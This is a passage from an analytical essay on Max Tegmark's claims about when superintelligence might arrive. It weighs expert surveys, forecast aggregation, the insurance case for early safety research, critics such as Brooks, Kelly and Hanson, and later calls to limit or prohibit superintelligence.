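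All of this concerns human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that milestone. The median for all respondents was 75%, but for the most-cited researchers it was 50%. That group's median date for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2070, exactly 30 years before the end of Tegmark's period, so one can multiply:

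0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

A typical member of this eminent group would therefore put the probability of superintelligence by 2100 at about 45% or more. The figure could be higher because the calculation leaves out human-level AI that arrives after 2070, and superintelligence that takes more than 30 years to follow but still arrives by 2100. The estimate is rough because only 29 of these researchers replied, possibly none of them holds both median views, and the time from human-level AI to superintelligence might depend on when human-level AI arrives. The same method applied to the 2023 survey gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% by 2077, and so at least 30% by 2100. Both estimates are far from 0% and 100%, which supports Tegmark more directly than the median date he cites.

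The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a more recent source, polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. When the panel started in 2025, its experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AI will beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert dated it to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047.

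The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the superforecasters' median probability for the milestone was 80%, evidently for its arriving this century, and that the experts' was similar. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' median views, 2047 and 80%, would put the chance of the milestone arriving by 2047 at half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%. The milestone is close to Tegmark's AGI rather than superintelligence, though it requires AI to beat very good professionals and leaves out cognitive tasks that nobody does for a living.

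### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote to 193 leading researchers who were fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence itself, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years, and 25% chose never.

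Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He added the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He was partly trying to challenge Bostrom, who had relied on his survey with Müller. Etzioni thought its respondents were a poor sample of the field.

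Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2016 survey, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom also thought the survey medians put too little weight on late dates. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the outcome, and the most-cited researchers they surveyed gave on average a 13% chance that human-level AI would be on balance bad for humanity and a further 8% chance of an existential catastrophe.

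Dafoe and Russell were right that one can expect a danger in fifty years and still want to prepare for it, which is Tegmark's position. The poll gives little information about 2100, since "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500. It does show that Tegmark's opponents are real, because a quarter of the fellows who replied, some of the most distinguished people in the field, thought that superintelligence would never come.

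### What follows from disagreement

Tegmark infers from the surveys that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know". If this means that nobody knows what will happen, it is true. But disagreement doesn't stop anyone from estimating the odds. Suppose that seven experts put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 90% and three put it at 20%. The average is

(7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.69.

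Someone with no other information could reasonably bet on it at about two to one.

One justification for averaging is that we can't tell which of the ten experts understands the question best. If each is equally likely to be the one we should believe, 69% is the right probability. A safer justification, which doesn't require deciding whom to believe, is that when a group's members disagree, their averaged forecast is more accurate than they are on average. We can measure this by the square of each forecast's distance from the outcome, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0, so that a lower score is better. If superintelligence arrives, the ten experts score 0.199 on average, and the 69% forecast scores 0.096. If it doesn't arrive, they score 0.579 on average, and the 69% forecast scores 0.476.

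But this only guarantees that the average does better than an expert picked at random. If the experts all make the same mistake, averaging won't remove it. The surveys before 2016 mostly agreed that the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% between 2040 and 2050, but AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* attributes this agreement mostly to people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions. To the extent that this is true, a hundred of their forecasts are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

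An average can also be too cautious. If two experts start from even odds and each reaches 90% from entirely separate evidence, their average is 90%, but the combined evidence justifies about 99%. Nobody knows how much of their evidence AI researchers share, so it's hard to say how far the 69% should move in either direction.

Relying on the average forecast also requires some evidence that the respondents can forecast. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and they count the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, but on geopolitical questions, which are quite different from predicting a new technology decades ahead.

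The average also depends on who answers. Suppose people in the 90% camp are twice as likely to reply as people in the 20% camp. A survey of a large field with the same seven-to-three split would then collect fourteen answers of 90% for every three of 20%, and the average would rise from 69% to 78% without anyone changing their mind.

Müller and Bostrom had good reason to worry about bias in their sample. Of their 170 responses, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organized or hosted, including 72 from the AGI conferences. AI Impacts points out that people who choose to work on AGI were probably optimistic about it to begin with, though they may also know the most about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied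 and got three more answers. These didn't suggest that the missing people expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

Grace and colleagues dealt better with the risk that people who reply differ from those who don't. They left the subject out of their invitation so that people couldn't decide whether to reply based on their views about it. They also looked up 399 researchers who hadn't answered, and found that they had more citations and longer careers. Among the people who did answer, neither citations nor career length predicted the dates they gave. This makes a large bias less likely, but the majority who didn't answer may still have thought differently for some other reason.

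The share of people who reject the idea depends heavily on who is asked and how. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only about 1% said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 10%. If people who reject the idea give a probability of 0% and everyone else gives 90%, the average is 53% when 41% reject it and 89% when 1% do.

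## The case for early safety research and the charge of one-sidedness

Tegmark's advice to start safety research early doesn't depend on whether the right average is 53% or 89%. On the Future of Life Institute's web page, he compares such research to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance without expecting their house to burn down, and people can support a modest investment in safety research if they consider the risk "merely non-negligible".

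### The insurance argument in numbers

Early research is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that superintelligence arrives this century, *r* is how much early research would lower the chance of disaster if it does arrive, *L* is the loss in a disaster and *c* is the cost of the research. Tegmark gives no figures. Suppose *p* is 5%, far below what most of the surveys imply, *r* is one percentage point, and *L* is $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Then

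0.05 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $50 billion.

So even a fairly firm skeptic should accept spending up to $50 billion. Elon Musk's pledge to fund safety research, which came out of the Puerto Rico conference, was for $10 million. With the same *p* and *L*, the pledge would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of disaster by two in a million.

People pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back, because a fire could ruin them, so a cautious society might spend more on safety research than the formula gives. But the comparison is imperfect, because an insurer pays out after a fire, whereas research protects nobody unless it works. If nobody can usefully study the safety of a machine that nobody knows how to build, *r* is close to zero and the argument fails, however large *p* is. *r* could even be negative, if efforts to reduce the risk end up increasing it. Musk and the researcher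 Ilya Sutskever, both guests in Puerto Rico, helped found OpenAI later that year, partly out of worry about advanced AI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a race among AI companies.

The formula also compares early research with no research, but the real alternative is later research. Suppose the work takes thirty years and is useless until it is finished. Researchers who start in 2017 finish in 2047, and those who wait ten years finish in 2057. The delay does harm only if superintelligence arrives between those dates. If the 5% chance is spread evenly over the years from 2017 to 2100, the chance of arrival in that decade is about 0.6%, and starting at once is worth about $6 billion, not $50 billion. That is still far more than anyone was spending in 2017. But this estimate depends on the chance of arrival in one particular decade, which is much harder to know than whether the chance by 2100 is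 above zero.

### Ng and Brooks

Andrew Ng told Tegmark that concern about AI risk might do harm by drawing attention away from other work and holding back the field. If so, *c* includes the harm from delaying AI's benefits. Tegmark answers that Ng does care about safety but expects AGI later, and so gives priority to nearer problems. That makes the disagreement partly about *p* and partly about what else the same researchers could be doing, since the work has to do more good than its alternatives, not just have benefits greater than *c*. A $10 million program seems unlikely to slow down AI, so Ng's objection has more force against a much larger effort.

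In December 2014, Rodney Brooks told Tegmark, who was then 47, that he was 100% sure superintelligence would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed to ask whether he didn't mean 99%, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%." His claim differs from the "impossible" myth, which is about the year 2100. Martin Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, asked leading researchers when AGI would be at least 50% likely. Brooks answered 2200, which Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) contrasted with the technologist Ray Kurzweil's 2029. If Brooks gives AGI no chance before 2050 and spreads his 50% evenly over the next 150 years, he should put the chance by 2100 at about 17%. That estimate is for AGI, not superintelligence, but it is more than three times the 5% in the calculation above.

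His better arguments are about *r*. In an essay on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI, Brooks (2017) accepts that AGI is possible in principle, though he thinks humans may not be smart enough to build it. One sin is to imagine, as Hollywood does, that a new technology arrives in an otherwise unchanged world. He expects people to deal with machines that are merely arrogant or annoying long before anyone builds a malevolent superintelligence, and to adjust both the machines and the world along the way. He thinks researchers found the problem of aligning AI with human values intellectually interesting and then oversold it as urgent. He also considers it hopeless to look for mathematical proofs of safety. He points out that people lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them, and that large teams can't prove even a 1,000-line program secure against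 hackers.

People can adjust to a new technology along the way only if they survive their early mistakes, and Tegmark doubts that they always will. He says that people learned to live with fire by messing up repeatedly and then inventing the fire extinguisher, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. With a powerful enough technology, Tegmark argues, a single accident could outweigh all the benefits, which is why society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than of mousetraps. Hanson replies that excessive precaution has arguably killed nuclear power. Because technology has mostly advanced gradually, he thinks it usually makes sense to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent others like them.

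This dispute is mostly about whether the first serious failure would be survivable, and less about when superintelligence might arrive. The case for waiting has weakened since 2017 because researchers now have capable AI systems whose failures they can study. Someone who agreed with Hanson in 2017 could therefore support safety research today without changing their mind.

Some of Brooks's evidence is now out of date. He wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course, and that a system that labeled a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" couldn't describe a Frisbee's shape. Chatbots can now do both easily. Yet Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that the forecasts with specific dates he made in 2018 were, if anything, "a little too optimistic". He predicted that the next big thing in AI would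 come no earlier than 2023, but admits he had no idea it would be large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

His view hasn't changed much since. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still says that no robot before 2050 will understand people as a six-year-old does. But his successful predictions are largely about things like driverless taxis, electric cars and spaceflight, where progress depends on factories, regulators and customers. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he separates research from deployment and says that each technology that reshaped the world economy needed more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so. His good record on how fast technologies spread is weak evidence about when someone will build the first superintelligent system.

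### Kelly and Larson

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, attacked the idea of superintelligence itself in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), and named Tegmark among the people worried about it. Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He adds that engineers must always trade one strength against another, so no single machine will do everything better than people.

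Tegmark also rejects a single scale of intelligence. In chapter 2 of his book, he calls one program more intelligent than others if it is at least as good as them at every goal and better at one or more. That gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning. Kelly's point about trade-offs doesn't rule out a machine that is smarter than humans in this sense, since it would only have to beat people, not the best specialized machine at each task. It could also combine many specialized parts.

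Kelly is more convincing about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on living cells take days or years however clever the experimenter is, and inventing better minds probably takes experiments too. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would turn into superintelligence within days, but it matters much less to whether superintelligence arrives by 2100. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on a Princeton University blog, agrees that the singularity isn't imminent but calls it "almost certain" that machines will eventually surpass us, quite possibly within our lifetimes.

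At the end of his essay, Kelly grants that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero and says that people should work on making AI friendly. He compares the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which justifies supporting an asteroid-defense foundation but shouldn't govern city planning. This is Tegmark's insurance argument for a modest precaution. Tegmark can persuade even a critic who calls superhuman AI a myth only because he asks for so little.

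In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Larson also uses the word "myth", but only for one of the two beliefs Tegmark rejects, that human-level AI is inevitable. He calls the future of AI a scientific unknown, which is close to Tegmark's "we simply don't know". He thinks the belief in inevitability does damage now, because researchers who assume that the current path leads to AGI have no reason to look for the ideas they are missing. His warning about hype is fair, but safety research doesn't require anyone to believe that AGI is inevitable.

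### Are the two myths really a pair?

Tegmark presents the two myths as equals, but his case for safety research only requires him to refute the myth that superintelligence by 2100 is impossible. Research is worth nothing if *p* is 0, but the sum in the example rises from $50 billion to $1 trillion if *p* is 1. People who think superintelligence is inevitable therefore have more reason to pay for safety research, and talking them out of that belief weakens the case. A suspicious reader might conclude that Tegmark rejects "inevitable" mainly to look even-handed when he rejects "impossible".

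Two reviewers of *Life 3.0* make related complaints. Hanson, who was at the Puerto Rico conference, objects that Tegmark asks for humility from people who are sure something won't happen but bases his own scenario largely on what he "suspects". Hanson is writing about a different part of the book, in which an AI improves itself within days and one group takes over the world. Leonardo Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, calls the book "a technofuturist version of Pascal's wager" and complains that Tegmark ignores the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence and recognizes no limits except the laws of physics.

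Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if the chance that God exists is small, because the possible reward is infinite. The usual objection is that an infinite reward makes *any* chance decisive, so the argument works equally well for rival gods. Tegmark's version mostly avoids this objection, because the loss in the example is finite and the surveys suggest that *p* is well above 5%. But no comparable evidence supports any particular value of *r*, and if *L* is large enough, one can get almost any answer by adjusting *r*.

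Tegmark's best reply to the charge of one-sidedness is that the stakes are unequal even if the evidence is balanced. Unnecessary research wastes some money, while a lack of research might lead to an irreversible disaster. A homeowner who is unsure whether the house will burn down isn't being one-sided by buying insurance.

Rejecting "inevitable" also serves another purpose in the book, which asks readers what sort of future they want. That question is less interesting if the answer can't change anything. Some experts did hold the belief Tegmark rejects. Kelly describes a panel of nine who all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far off. He seems to mean a panel that Tegmark chaired in January 2017, at the Institute's conference in Asilomar, California.

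All this answers the suspicion that Tegmark is only pretending to be balanced, but it doesn't answer Impett's criticism. In the passage on timelines, Tegmark represents the skeptics by two men who were wrong about other technologies, and leaves out the engineering reasons that skeptics give.

### "Only a few years away"

One can also object that Tegmark was too relaxed. He calls it a myth that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away. That was a fair report of opinion in 2016, but readers could easily take it as reassurance that superhuman AI is decades away, which doesn't follow.

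Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained why in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), published two months after Tegmark's book. He begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke fill a room where groups of three students were answering a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when they began to cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, and he thinks nothing will make it socially safe to act on concern about AGI in the same way.

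He adds that, even for scientists, "key technological developments still seem decades away, five years before they show up". If that is often true, an expert estimate of "decades" is little comfort. But this doesn't show that AGI is close, since a technology that really is decades away looks the same. Yudkowsky's essay supports Tegmark's advice to start early without waiting for a signal, and the Future of Life Institute recommends the essay on its myths page.

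In August 2026, the Institute's website still called it a myth that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is "only a few years away." By then, many prominent people who worried about AI did think it might be that close. The debate among skeptics had changed too. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and remarked that many more people would have disagreed a few months earlier. Annual predictions usually look only a year or two ahead, so this doesn't mean that he expects AGI in 2028. But in 2016 hardly anyone would have bothered to deny that AGI was coming within two years. The short dates may well be wrong, since the typical expert in the surveys still expects AGI to take decades, but it is no longer a misunderstanding to say that worried people believe them.

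Tegmark was among those who changed their minds. In an essay for Time in April 2023, he wrote that superintelligence was a nearer problem than climate change or most people's retirement. In *The Hopium Wars*, from October 2024, he argued that AGI was on course to arrive before anyone knew how to control it. If he is right, the decades he wanted to set aside for safety research are no longer available.

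### Choosing not to build it

In its general introduction to AI, the Future of Life Institute describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. The Institute says the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". But in March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it went further with a short statement. The many signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

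The meaning of "not inevitable" therefore changed. In 2016 Tegmark meant only that no one could know whether superintelligence was coming. By 2025 the Institute was saying, in effect, that people could decide not to build it. Larson would agree that it isn't inevitable, but because science may lack the necessary ideas. If he were right and those ideas never came, a prohibition would be pointless.

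The insurance argument can't justify a prohibition by itself, because a prohibition makes *c* much larger. Suppose that forgoing superintelligence costs the world $20 trillion in lost benefits. With *L* still at $100 trillion, *p* × *r* has to exceed 20%. Even if superintelligence would otherwise be certain, the prohibition must lower the chance of disaster by more than 20 percentage points, which is possible only if that chance starts above 20%. A larger *L* lowers the threshold, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than one year's output. A "merely non-negligible" risk is therefore enough to justify some research, but a ban requires either a high risk or an enormous loss.

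Whether the risk is that high is still in dispute. A Lawfare reviewer finds the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. The reviewer says the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Brooks addressed the last question in 2017, when he predicted that people would adapt along the way.

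Some people building the technology now also talk about superintelligence as a choice. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their plan is much weaker than a prohibition because companies could continue as long as they met each test, and it works only if rival companies agree to it and comply.

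That condition is hard to meet. Each company can choose not to build superintelligence, but if others go ahead, its restraint may only delay superintelligence. The chance of superintelligence by 2100 therefore depends on how hard it is to build and on whether companies and governments can reach and enforce agreements. AI researchers have no special expertise in such agreements.
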